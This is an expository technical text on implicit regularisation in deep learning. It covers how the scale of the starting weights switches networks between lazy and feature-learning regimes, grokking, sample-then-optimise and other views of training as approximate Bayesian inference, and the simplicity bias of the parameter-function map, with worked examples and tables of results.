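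Width can have the same effect. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the limiting case of an infinitely wide network under standard scaling, where the weights barely move and training becomes equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that rescaling a finite network's output can also put it into either regime, without changing its width.

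### A network small enough to solve exactly

Woodworth and colleagues worked out the whole transition for a diagonal linear network. It computes $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, like linear regression, but each $w_i$ is built from two trainable weights:

$$w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2, \qquad u_i = v_i = s \text{ at the start.}$$

Every $w_i$ is therefore zero at the start, whatever the value of $s$. The starting function is always the same, so any effect of $s$ must come from the size of the weights.

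Take the single data point from the previous section, $x = (1, 2)$ with $y = 5$, so that the perfect fits satisfy $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. With tiny steps on half the squared error, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = 4\,(5 - f)\,x_i\,(u_i^2 + v_i^2).$$

In ordinary linear regression, the last factor would be constant. Here it is nearly constant if $s$ is large, because small relative changes in $u$ and $v$ are enough to fit the data. The solution then moves in a straight line from $(0, 0)$ towards $(1, 2)$. If $s$ is small, $u_1$ and $u_2$ must grow many times over, exponentially at first, like the components of a two-layer linear network. The second input is twice as large as the first, so $u_2$ grows at twice the exponential rate and eventually accounts for almost all of the fit.

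The product $u_i v_i$ stays constant during training, which leads to an exact solution:

$$w_i = 2s^2 \sinh(x_i \nu),$$

where ν is whatever number makes the fit perfect.

| $s$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Prediction on $(2, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 | 5.01 | 2.96 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 | 5.89 | 2.58 | −2.11 |
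| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 | 6.21 | 2.51 | −2.46 |

At $s = 3$, no trainable weight changes by more than 6 per cent. At $s = 0.01$, $u_2$ grows about 158-fold and $u_1$ about 13-fold. Large starting weights lead to $(1, 2)$, the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares. Small starting weights lead close to $(0, 2.5)$, the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute values.

With more examples and more inputs, Woodworth and colleagues proved that training, if it reaches a perfect fit, reaches the one that minimises

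$$Q_s(w) = s^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{s^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4 + z^2} + z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{z}{2}.$$

For small $z$, $q(z)$ is about $z^2/4$, and for large $z$ it grows like $|z|\log|z|$, only slightly faster than $|z|$. Shrinking the starting weights is therefore like replacing a Gaussian prior on the $w_i$ with Williams's Laplace prior, although the objective contains neither prior's penalty term.

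Which solution predicts better depends on the target. If only $r$ of $d$ inputs matter, the small-start solution needs on the order of $r \log d$ examples, while the large-start solution needs on the order of $d$. With 5 relevant inputs out of 1,000, that is roughly 35 examples compared with 1,000, ignoring constant factors. If many inputs matter a little, a penalty that spreads the weight among them suits the target better.

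Small starting weights also make training slow, because the gradient vanishes near zero. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) derived an exact trade-off on sparse problems, where smaller starting weights give a lower test error but slower convergence. To get close to the smallest sum of absolute values, a two-layer diagonal network may need an exponentially small $s$. With three or more layers, $s$ can be much larger.

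*Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) found that, in diagonal networks, test error falls less during the final approach to zero training error when the starting weights are larger. Stopping early would therefore give up more improvement in a network whose weights started small.

### What the linear regime costs

Chizat and colleagues tested whether the linear regime could explain why real networks succeed. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer ReLU network with 50 hidden units on 1,000 examples generated by a network with 3. Test error rose with the scale of the starting weights, then levelled off at the error of the linearised model. Even when stopped at the best point in training, networks with large starting weights did badly.

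They then trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each once in the usual way and once with its output multiplied by ten million, which forces it into the linear regime.

| Network | Regime | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | Standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11 | Linear | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet | Standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet | Linear | 55.0% | 56.7% |

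Linearised networks generalise less badly than the gap of 28 to 34 points suggests, because they failed to fit the training set rather than overfitting it. Some directions in the linearised problem were so flat that gradient descent made almost no progress along them. Chizat and colleagues mention another linearised network, designed to avoid this problem, that reached 77.4 per cent accuracy without data augmentation. That is still well below what ordinary training achieves, so the linear regime is unlikely to explain why ordinarily trained networks do so well.

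For MLPs, the MNIST experiment is a cleaner comparison, because all the networks fitted the training set. Woodworth and colleagues also trained a version in which only the output layer was adjusted and the hidden layer kept its random starting values. Its test error was 2.7 per cent. The fully trained network with large starting weights had an error of 2.4 per cent, so it gained little from training its hidden layer. They concluded that earlier successes with very wide unregularised MLPs, such as those of Neyshabur and colleagues, depended on starting weights small enough to avoid the linear regime.

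### Error inherited from the starting function

Large starting weights can also harm generalisation more directly, by making the random starting function larger. In *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) worked out how much of that function remains after training in the linear regime.

Let $A(y)$ be the function that training would find for the targets $y$ if the starting function were zero. For a starting function $f_0$ with values $f_0(X)$ on the training inputs, the trained network computes

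$$f = A(y) + f_0 - A\big(f_0(X)\big).$$

The last two terms are the part of $f_0$ that the network could not have reconstructed from $f_0$'s values on the training inputs. We can check the formula on the earlier regression example, where training from $(3, 0)$ ended at $(3.4, 0.8)$. The zero-start solution for a target of 5 is $(1, 2)$. The starting function outputs 3 on the training input, and the zero-start solution for a target of 3 is $(0.6, 1.2)$. The formula gives $(1, 2) + (3, 0) - (0.6, 1.2) = (3.4, 0.8)$.

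If the random starting functions average to zero, the expected squared test error is the error of the zero-start solution plus the average squared size of this remainder. A random starting function therefore never reduces this error on average. More data shrink the remainder because they determine more of $f_0$. The remainder is mostly rapid variation between training points, since networks tend to fit their data with slowly varying functions.

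A symmetric start makes the network's starting function zero. One makes two copies of the network with identical starting weights and trains the difference of their outputs, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The division keeps the neural tangent kernel the same. Shrinking the starting weights would also shrink the starting function, but it would change the kernel and could take the network out of the linear regime.

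Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried this on ten points from the curve $\sin(4x)$, using a network with two hidden layers of 5,000 units and starting weights about ten times the usual size. The ordinary network's curve fluctuated between the points, while the curve from the symmetric start passed through them much more smoothly. On Boston house prices, with 400 training examples, the formula closely predicted the ordinary network's outputs, and the symmetric start gave a much lower test error. Outside the linear regime, the symmetric start also helped an MLP with four hidden layers of 400 units on MNIST, but mainly early in training.

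The formula applies to squared error and similar losses, not to classifiers trained on log loss, whose weights keep growing. The starting weights can matter for these classifiers too, depending on the optimiser. *Watch Your Step* (2026) constructed networks and data on which the starting weights can lead Adam, under some step-size schedules, to almost any of a wide range of final directions. No single implicit penalty can therefore describe where these runs end. Large early gradients fix Adam's step size for each weight, and these step sizes then determine the direction of all later growth.

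### Grokking

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that networks learning arithmetic could fit all their training examples while scoring near chance on new ones, then generalise almost perfectly after much more training. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) reproduced it in a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained with a small weight decay on 40 per cent of all sums modulo 97. Training accuracy reached 100 per cent within a million steps, while test accuracy was still near chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100 per cent only after about ten times as many steps.

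In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) showed that starting weights that are too large can produce the same delay on ordinary tasks. They trained a tanh MLP with two hidden layers of 100 units on 100 examples labelled by another network of the same shape. With starting weights at half the default size, it generalised quickly with or without weight decay. At twice the default size, it did not generalise without weight decay, generalised late with a decay constant of 0.03, and generalised sooner with a constant of 1. The time to generalise was inversely proportional to the decay constant, while the time to fit the training set did not depend on it. They also induced grokking in a ReLU MLP on MNIST by enlarging its starting weights and using only 1,000 training images.

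Liu and colleagues argue that networks generalise best when the overall size of their weights is in a certain range. Once the data are fitted, weight decay shrinks large weights in proportion to $e^{-\alpha t}$, so a network whose weights start $c$ times too large reaches that range after a time of about $(\log c)/\alpha$. Lyu and colleagues objected that this cannot be the full explanation for ReLU classifiers. In a network without biases, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every predicted class unchanged, so the size of the weights cannot matter by itself.

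Their own explanation is a change of regime. For smooth networks in which scaling the weights only scales the output, they proved that a large start with a small weight decay leads first to the solution of the linear regime. During this phase, weight decay shrinks the weights while their direction stays almost the same. When the factor $s e^{-\alpha t}$ has fallen to about 1, at

$$t \approx \frac{\log s}{\alpha},$$

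the linear approximation breaks down. Soon afterwards the network satisfies the first-order conditions for the widest margin. With α = 0.0001, raising $s$ from 10 to 100 moves the switch from $t \approx 23{,}000$ to $t \approx 46{,}000$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size.

The switch does not always help. If the linear solution suits the data better, test accuracy starts high and then drops suddenly, which Lyu and colleagues call "misgrokking". They produced both outcomes with the same diagonal network by changing the data.

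However, *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) shows that grokking does not require weight decay. It occurred in two-layer MLPs trained without weight decay, while the weights were growing. One task was to learn the square of the input's component along a single hidden direction in $D$ dimensions. A fixed kernel needs on the order of $D^2$ examples for this, while a network that learns features needs only on the order of $D$. When the number of examples is between these two, a network that starts in the linear regime first fits the training data in a way that predicts new data poorly, and generalises once its hidden units have turned towards the hidden direction. Scaling up the network's output lengthened this delay, and scaling it down removed it. On this account, large starting weights delay generalisation because they put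 the network in the linear regime.

This fits the other results better than an account based on weight size alone. Even Liu and colleagues had one case without weight decay, in which a network predicting a property of molecules started with large weights and its test error fell late. *Position* (2025) attributes grokking to a poor start in the linear regime, which one can avoid by shrinking the starting weights relative to the targets. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes weight decay as triggering or speeding up the move between regimes.

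Weight size remains a good indicator of when the switch will happen. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that, in a given set-up, networks grokked at nearly the same overall weight size even when the learning rate varied tenfold. But that size was about 49 with a decay constant of 3, 55 with a constant of 1, and 63 with a constant of 0.3, so there is no universal threshold. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), it is still unclear whether weight size causes the delay.

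Grokking without weight decay can also be unreliable. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes a network with 12,000 parameters trained on addition modulo 10. It grokked in 20 per cent of runs without weight decay, 27 per cent with a weight decay constant of 0.01, 90 per cent with 0.1 and none with 1.0. On this task, the implicit preference for a general solution was often too weak or too slow to produce grokking on its own.

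### Is the regularisation built in by hand?

If results depend this much on the starting scale, it may be misleading to call these networks unregularised. Practitioners settled on the standard scales over years of experience, presumably keeping the ones that gave good results. On this view, they set a penalty by hand, through their choice of $s$ instead of α.

Some evidence suggests that standard starting weights are already small enough to generalise well. In the experiments of Woodworth and colleagues, the standard scale lay just outside the linear regime, in a range where test error was low and training was still easy. They suggested that this was no coincidence, given how much effort has gone into designing starting weights. Liu and colleagues attribute the rarity of grokking in practice to standard starting weights usually being no larger than the range that generalises well.

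The standard scale also produces a simple starting function. Kubo, Banno and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, found that the output of untrained ReLU MLPs changed almost linearly along the straight line between data points. Adding hidden units to a two-layer network adds more kinks but makes each one smaller, so the total bending hardly changes. A wider network therefore starts out no more irregular, but only because the standard formula makes the weights smaller as the layers get wider.

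However, the usual rule for ReLU networks was designed to keep signals at about the same size from layer to layer, so that gradients neither vanish nor explode. It draws each weight with variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of units feeding into it. Its derivation doesn't use test error, and Chizat and colleagues consider such a scaling practically mandatory for very wide networks with more than two layers. Good generalisation may have helped the rule to stay in use, but most alternatives had already been ruled out because networks could not be trained with them.

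The scale also does not need fine tuning, at least on MNIST, where test error was about the same for every scale up to twice the standard one. The best setting can vary with the task, and *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that networks between the two regimes sometimes generalise better than those at either extreme.

The objection is strongest for tasks such as modular arithmetic, where a network must learn new features to predict anything. In these tasks, the starting scale can determine whether an unregularised network generalises within any practical training time. On MNIST, the scale changed accuracy by one percentage point. An MLP with starting weights 50 times too large still classified 97.6 per cent of new digits correctly, which a well-chosen scale cannot explain. If such a network stays close to the linear regime, its success depends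 mainly on a kernel that the architecture and the distribution of the random weights largely determined before training.

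## Ordinary training as approximate Bayesian inference

If the distribution of a network's random starting weights shapes what it learns, one can treat that distribution as an implicit prior. Some researchers go further and treat training as an approximate draw from the corresponding posterior. Each run starts from one random draw of the weights, which gradient descent then adjusts to fit the data. MacKay warned that a weight setting can be plausible without being one that an algorithm finds. This concern would not apply if trained weights followed the posterior, because training would then reach weight settings in proportion to their plausibility. The distribution of starting weights would then act as a regulariser, even in a network trained without a regularisation term.

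### A model in which the claim is exactly true

For linear regression, the claim is a theorem. The procedure is known as "sample-then-optimise", after Matthews, Hron and colleagues (2017), *Sample-then-optimize posterior sampling for Bayesian linear models*. We can check it on the earlier example with a single data point, $x = (1, 2)$ and $y = 5$, where the perfect fits form the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. Draw both starting weights from a standard Gaussian and describe them by two perpendicular coordinates:

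$$u = \frac{w_1 + 2w_2}{\sqrt5}, \qquad v = \frac{2w_1 - w_2}{\sqrt5}.$$

A standard Gaussian looks the same from every direction, so $u$ and $v$ are independent standard Gaussians too. Gradient descent moves the weights only along $(1, 2)$. It therefore sets $u$ to $\sqrt5$ and leaves $v$ at its starting value, so the end points are

$$(w_1, w_2) = (1, 2) + \frac{v}{\sqrt5}\,(2, -1), \qquad v \sim \mathcal N(0, 1).$$

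Now take the same Gaussian as a prior and suppose that the target contains no noise. The data then determine only that $u = \sqrt5$. Since $v$ is independent of $u$, its distribution does not change, and the posterior is exactly the distribution of end points above. The same argument applies with more examples, because training fixes every component of the weights in the span of the inputs and leaves the rest unchanged.

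Even here, the prior alone determines the predictions on inputs that the data don't constrain. On $(2, -1)$, the trained models' predictions have mean 0 and standard deviation 2.24, the same as before training.

The proof requires the starting weights to have the same variance in every direction that training can change. Suppose that $w_1$ starts at a random value $a$ but $w_2$ always starts at 0. If this starting distribution is the prior, $w_2$ is certainly 0, so the posterior puts $w_1$ at 5. Gradient descent, however, changes $w_2$ and ends at $(1 + 0.8a,\ 2 - 0.4a)$, which averages to $(1, 2)$.

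The proof also needs noiseless targets. If the target has noise of variance 1, a posterior draw should not fit it exactly. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, describe a remedy due to Osband and colleagues, which adds fresh noise $\varepsilon$ to the target in each run and penalises distance from the starting weights $w_0$. In our example, one would minimise

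$$\tfrac12\,(5 + \varepsilon - w_1 - 2w_2)^2 + \tfrac12\,\|w - w_0\|^2.$$

Across runs, $u$ then has mean 1.86 and variance 1/6, which are the correct posterior values. But the second term is weight decay centred on $w_0$, which is explicit regularisation. Training to zero error without that term gives, at best, a draw from the posterior under the assumption that the labels have no noise.

### Very wide networks

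An MLP is not linear in its weights, but a very wide one can behave almost as if it were. Its output before training is a sum of many independent random terms, one for each unit in the last hidden layer. By the central limit theorem, its outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution as the width grows. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process, and when its mean is zero, the covariance

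$$G(x, x') = \mathbb E\big[f_0(x)\, f_0(x')\big]$$

describes it completely. Neal derived this limit in 1994, and later work extended it to deep networks.

Bayesian inference is easy with a Gaussian process. Given one training input $x_1$ with a noiseless target $y$, one obtains a posterior draw by correcting a draw $f_0$ from the prior:

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + a\,\big(y - f_0(x_1)\big), \qquad a = \frac{G(x, x_1)}{G(x_1, x_1)}.$$

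The factor $a$ determines how much a correction at $x_1$ carries over to $x$. Suppose we freeze the hidden layers at their random starting values and train only the last layer. The network is linear in the last layer's weights, which start with equal variances, so sample-then-optimise applies with the hidden units as inputs. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) explains that training then produces exact posterior draws for the infinitely wide network.

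Training all the layers gives a formula of the same form, but with the neural tangent kernel in place of $G$:

$$a = \frac{K(x, x_1)}{K(x_1, x_1)}.$$

The kernel $K$ equals $G$ plus a contribution from the weights of the earlier layers, so the two values of $a$ usually differ. An example is a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, scaled so that $G(x, x) = 1$ for inputs of length 1. For two such inputs at an angle of 60 degrees, $G = 0.609$ and $K = 0.942$, while $K(x, x) = 2$. If the first input has a target of 1, the predictions on the second are as follows.

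| What training changes | Mean prediction | Variance across starts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 0 | 1 |
| The last layer only (exact posterior) | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Both layers | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Both layers, with He and colleagues' correction | 0.47 | 1.56 |

Ordinary training of both layers gives a spread similar to that of the exact posterior but a different mean. Lee and colleagues conclude that full training does not in general sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model. A network with linear units and no biases is an exception, because its two kernels are proportional.

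The mismatch has the same cause as in the example where $w_2$ always started at 0. Training adjusts the earlier layers, but the starting function lacks the variance that a linear model with those extra adjustable directions would have under its prior. He and colleagues restore it by adding a fixed random function to the network:

$$\delta(x) = \nabla f(x; w_0)\cdot w^*.$$

Here $w^*$ is a second random draw of the weights, with the last layer set to zero. Gradient descent never changes δ. The sum $f_0 + \delta$ has covariance $K$, so in the limit of infinite width, training all layers on squared error now produces exact draws from the posterior under a prior with covariance $K$.

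The correction leaves the mean prediction unchanged and never reduces the variance. For a single network, variance only adds to the expected squared error, so a network trained in the ordinary way predicts better on average than one of these exact posterior draws. The correction is useful when many networks are averaged, because it helps them represent uncertainty more accurately. He and colleagues compared ensembles of ten MLPs, each with two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units, trained on MNIST. The corrected ensemble's error on new digits was about 0.2 per cent higher than the ordinary one's. But when the test also included pictures of letters, on which every answer counted as wrong, the corrected ensemble was less often confident about the letters, and its error among predictions made with at least 60 per cent confidence was over 15 per cent lower.

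Real networks can follow this theory closely if they are wide enough. Lee and colleagues trained 100 tanh networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, on 128 examples. Throughout training, the mean and variance of the networks' outputs matched the formulas for training all layers. They differed noticeably from the exact Bayesian prediction. However, the formulas assume squared error and hold only in the linear regime, which excludes many of the networks whose generalisation most needs explaining.

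### Early stopping as variational inference

A less demanding version of the claim says only that the distribution of trained weights approximates the posterior. Variational inference makes this precise. For any distribution $q$ over the weights,

$$\log P(D) \;\ge\; \mathbb E_q\big[\log P(D \mid w) + \log P(w)\big] + S[q], \qquad S[q] = -\mathbb E_q[\log q(w)].$$

The entropy $S[q]$ measures how spread out $q$ is. For a uniform distribution over a region, it is the logarithm of the region's volume. The two sides of the inequality are equal only if $q$ is the exact posterior, so a higher right-hand side means a better approximation. We normally choose a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and search it for the best $q$.

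Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference*, let gradient descent supply the family instead. If the starting weights follow a distribution $q_0$, the weights after $t$ steps follow some distribution $q_t$. Nobody can write $q_t$ down, but its entropy is easy to follow. A gradient step maps $w$ to $w - \eta\nabla E(w)$, which multiplies the volume of a small region by $|\det(I - \eta H)|$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $E$. The entropy therefore changes by the average of

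$$\log\big|\det(I - \eta H)\big| = \sum_i \log|1 - \eta\lambda_i|.$$

With the earlier eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.01 and a step size of 0.05, each step lowers the entropy by 0.693 + 0.051 + 0.0005, or about 0.745. Almost all of this comes from the steepest direction. A completely flat direction contributes nothing, just as it leaves MacKay's Occam factor unchanged.

The sum of the starting entropy, these changes along one training run, and the final values of $\log P(D \mid w)$ and $\log P(w)$ is an unbiased estimate of the lower bound. Early in training, the improving fit usually raises the bound. Later, the fit improves more slowly than the entropy falls, and the bound drops. The rule is to stop training at the peak, which requires no held-out data.

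An example with a single weight shows how good the approximation can be. Suppose that the prior and the starting distribution are both standard Gaussians, and that the error has curvature 10 and its minimum at $w = 1$. When gradient descent has covered a fraction $c$ of the distance to the minimum, the weight has mean $c$ and standard deviation $1 - c$ across runs. The bound peaks at $c = 0.76$. Runs stopped there have mean 0.76 and standard deviation 0.24, while the true posterior has mean 0.91 and standard deviation 0.30. At its peak, the bound is only 0.17 below the true log marginal likelihood, but no stopping time matches both the mean and the standard deviation of the posterior. By the time the mean reaches 0.91, the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.09.

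Computing the determinant exactly is impractical for a large network. Maclaurin and colleagues replace it with a slightly lower value, $-\eta\,\mathrm{tr}\,H - \eta^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H^2$, which they estimate from products of $H$ with random vectors. The computation per step grows only in proportion to the number of weights. The estimate remains a lower bound with random batches if the steps are small enough.

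Their tests had mixed results. On Boston house prices, they trained a network with 100 hidden units and no regularisation, and the estimated bound peaked at about the same training step as the held-out likelihood. On 50,000 MNIST digits, they used the bound to choose the number of hidden units. The bound began to fall beyond 30 units, while the test likelihood was highest at 300. They suspect that the estimate penalises weights that the data constrained early in training but that later stopped mattering.

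In another test, Maclaurin and colleagues altered gradient descent to leave weights short of their optimum in directions with small gradients. Moderate use of this change raised the bound but worsened both training and test performance. The bound was a tighter estimate for a poorer model, so it is not a safe way to compare training methods. It is also noisy, because it uses one run to represent a whole distribution. They thought it would need refinement before it could replace a validation set.

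The MNIST result matters most here because the bound favoured narrow networks on this test, and much of what needs explaining is why needlessly wide networks perform well. The bound also doesn't help with networks trained to zero error, because as training converges, the runs collapse together in every curved direction, their entropy falls without limit, and the bound goes to minus infinity.

### The noise in SGD

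In the accounts so far, the randomness comes from the starting weights. SGD also chooses its batches at random, and with a constant step size this noise keeps the weights moving around near a minimum. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) asked whether the weights SGD visits could be used as samples from the posterior.

Take one direction in weight space, with the minimum at zero. Let $a$ be the curvature of the objective averaged over $n$ examples, and let $c$ be the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. With batches of size $B$, each step shrinks the weight by a factor $1 - \eta a$ and adds noise of variance $\eta^2 c/B$. The variance $V$ of the weight stops changing when

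$$V = (1 - \eta a)^2\, V + \frac{\eta^2 c}{B}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V \approx \frac{\eta c}{2aB}$$

for small steps. The posterior variance is $1/(na)$, and the two agree if

$$\eta = \frac{2B}{nc}.$$

With 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and $c = 1$, this gives a step size of 0.004. Larger steps spread the SGD iterates too widely, and smaller ones keep them too close to the minimum.

Training uses the same step size in every direction. Mandt and colleagues proved that the best single step size is found by replacing $c$ with its average over all directions. The resulting distribution can still be far from the posterior. If the data come from the model and are plentiful, $c$ equals $a$ in every direction, and $V$ becomes $\eta/(2B)$ whatever the curvature. For curvatures of 10, 1 and 0.01, the best step size gives the following variances, multiplied by $n$.

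| Curvature $a$ | Posterior variance × $n$ | SGD variance × $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.27 |

SGD spreads equally in all three directions, while the posterior is over 30 times as wide along the flattest direction as along the steepest. SGD's variance in the flattest direction is less than a three-hundredth of the posterior's.

A matrix of step sizes proportional to the inverse of the gradient noise covariance can correct the shape. Mandt and colleagues compared this matrix with a single step size in linear and logistic regression, and measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. On a data set of wine ratings, the divergence was 18.7 with the single step size and 0.7 with the matrix. On a set of protein measurements, it fell from 1,000.9 to 1.8. A full matrix is impractical for a large network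 because its size grows as the square of the number of weights.

These results concern regularised training, because the objective that Mandt and colleagues minimise includes a term for the prior, which was weight decay in their experiments. Their derivation also requires the objective to have positive curvature in every direction. Without weight decay, the objective of an overparameterised network does not meet this condition where the network fits the data exactly.

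The noise in SGD also disappears at zero training error, so it can no longer produce samples. With squared error, each example's gradient is proportional to its error. Once a network fits every example exactly, every batch has a zero gradient and SGD stops changing the weights. Marusic, Wenger and colleagues (2026) note this in *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors*, where they compare SGD noise with noise that comes from the weights themselves.

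### What gradient descent would need in order to sample

A method called Langevin dynamics does turn gradient descent into a posterior sampler, by adding artificial noise to each step:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla M(w) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi, \qquad M = \alpha E_W + \beta E_D.$$

Here $M$ is MacKay's penalised error, $\epsilon$ sets the step size, and ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian vector at every step. Along a direction in which $\beta E_D$ has curvature λ, the variance settles when

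$$V = \Big(1 - \frac{\epsilon(\lambda + \alpha)}{2}\Big)^2 V + \epsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V \approx \frac{1}{\lambda + \alpha}.$$

This is the posterior variance in every direction. The same noise works for steep and flat directions because its size does not depend on the data. In practice, people often estimate the gradient from random batches, which adds batch noise to ξ. Mandt and colleagues showed that this extra noise spreads the samples too widely unless the steps are very small.

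The formula also shows what happens when an ingredient is missing.

- Without weight decay, a flat direction has $\lambda + \alpha = 0$. Nothing pulls the weight back, so each step adds ε to its variance and the weight wanders off for ever. There is no posterior to sample, because a prior with $\alpha = 0$ spreads its probability evenly over an infinite range.
- Without noise, $V$ falls to zero in every curved direction, and the run ends at a single point instead of visiting the posterior.
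- With noise of variance $T\epsilon$ instead of ε, the variance settles at $T/(\lambda + \alpha)$. For $T < 1$, the samples concentrate too tightly around the best fit. Ordinary gradient descent is the limit in which $T$ goes to zero.

Plain unregularised training lacks the weight decay and added noise of Langevin dynamics, so it does not sample a posterior in the same way, however long it runs. Langevin dynamics eventually stops depending on where it started, and its regularisation comes from α. Unregularised gradient descent keeps its starting values along every flat direction, so any resemblance between its results and a posterior must come from the initialisation. Geiping and colleagues found that full-batch training can generalise as well as SGD, which also counts against an explanation that relies on sampling noise.

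### Variational training without a prior term

Some recent work deliberately uses the starting point of training as a prior. Ordinary variational training fits a distribution over weights, usually a Gaussian, by minimising its expected error plus a penalty for departing from a chosen prior. Good priors for deep networks are hard to choose, and practitioners often shrink the penalty to prevent severe underfitting. In 2025, Wenger and colleagues proposed dropping the penalty entirely and relying on the starting distribution.

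Without the penalty, one might expect the distribution to collapse to a single best weight setting. In an overparameterised linear model it does not. Write a draw from the distribution as $w = \mu + Fz$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian vector and training adjusts both μ and the matrix $F$. For the data point $x = (1, 2)$, $y = 5$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\big[(x\cdot w - 5)^2\big] = (x\cdot\mu - 5)^2 + \|F^T x\|^2.$$

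The second term penalises spread only along $x$. Starting from $\mu = 0$ and $F = I$, gradient descent moves $\mu$ to $(1, 2)$ and removes the spread along $(1, 2)$, but leaves the spread along $(2, -1)$ unchanged. The result is the same distribution that sample-then-optimise produced, because if $\mu$ and $F$ have the same step size, each draw $\mu + Fz$ moves exactly as if gradient descent were training it separately.

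Wenger and colleagues extended the nearest-solution result from single weight settings to distributions over weights in overparameterised linear regression. They proved that, among all the distributions with zero expected error, gradient descent reaches the one closest to the starting distribution. They measure closeness by the 2-Wasserstein distance, whose square is the smallest average squared distance that draws from one distribution must move to become draws from the other.

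For a deep network, one has to estimate the expected error from a few random draws of the weights at each step. Marusic and colleagues found that this estimate has a regularising effect of its own. Gradient descent with step size η is stable on a quadratic error only if every curvature is below $2/\eta$, since otherwise $|1 - \eta\lambda|$ exceeds 1 and each step overshoots by more than the last. In deep networks, the largest curvature typically rises during training until it hovers near this limit, a phenomenon known as the edge of stability. With $r$ draws of the weights per step, the predicted limit becomes

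$$\frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1}{r\cdot\mathrm{SNR}}},$$

where SNR is the squared size of the average gradient divided by the variance of the gradient across draws. If SNR is 1, a single draw halves the limit to $1/\eta$, four draws give $1.6/\eta$, and 16 give $1.88/\eta$. Using fewer draws should therefore push training towards flatter solutions, which many researchers associate with better generalisation.

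The proofs guarantee only that sufficiently small steps reduce the expected error on average, for linear models and for smooth errors in general. They do not cover random batches or momentum. In experiments with a 34-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the largest curvature fell as the number of draws decreased from 16 to 1, in line with the formula once Marusic and colleagues had fitted the SNR to the measurements. Accuracy also rose on both ordinary and artificially corrupted test images. The variational method was about as accurate as standard training on ordinary images and more accurate on corrupted ones.

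Marusic and colleagues call this variational training rather than variational inference because they did not examine how good the learned distribution is. The experiments also provide little evidence about random starting weights as a prior, because only the first and last layers had a learned distribution and every other layer began with pretrained weights. Much of the useful structure in the starting network therefore came from earlier training.

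## The view that the architecture favours simple functions

A distribution over weights affects predictions only through the functions the weights compute. Many weight settings compute the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. Researchers at Oxford argue that the functions with the most settings are simple ones. If they are right, an optimiser that stops at the first zero-error setting it reaches will usually have found a simple function, even if the optimiser is not itself biased towards simple functions.

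### A prior over functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the rule that assigns a function to each weight setting the parameter-function map. If $p(w)$ is the distribution of the starting weights, the map turns it into a prior over functions,

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[w \text{ computes } f]\; p(w)\, dw,$$

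which is the probability that a randomly drawn network computes $f$. For a classifier on a finite set of inputs, a function is just a list of labels, so one can estimate $P(f)$ by drawing many networks and counting.

If the training labels contain no noise, Bayes' rule removes every function that does not fit them and rescales the rest:

$$P(f \mid D) = \frac{P(f)}{P(D)} \ \text{ if } f \text{ fits } D, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad P(D) = \sum_{f \text{ fits } D} P(f).$$

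The data leave the relative probabilities of the surviving functions unchanged, so any preference among them comes from the prior.

Even a single unit is biased towards simple functions. Suppose it outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > 0$ and 0 otherwise, with inputs of 0 or 1 and independent standard Gaussian weights. It always outputs 0 on $(0,0)$. Its outputs on the other three inputs are as follows.

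| Outputs on (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | When it happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Both weights negative | 1/4 |
| 1, 1, 1 | Both weights positive | 1/4 |
| 0, 1, 1 or 1, 0, 1 | Opposite signs, positive weight larger | 1/8 each |
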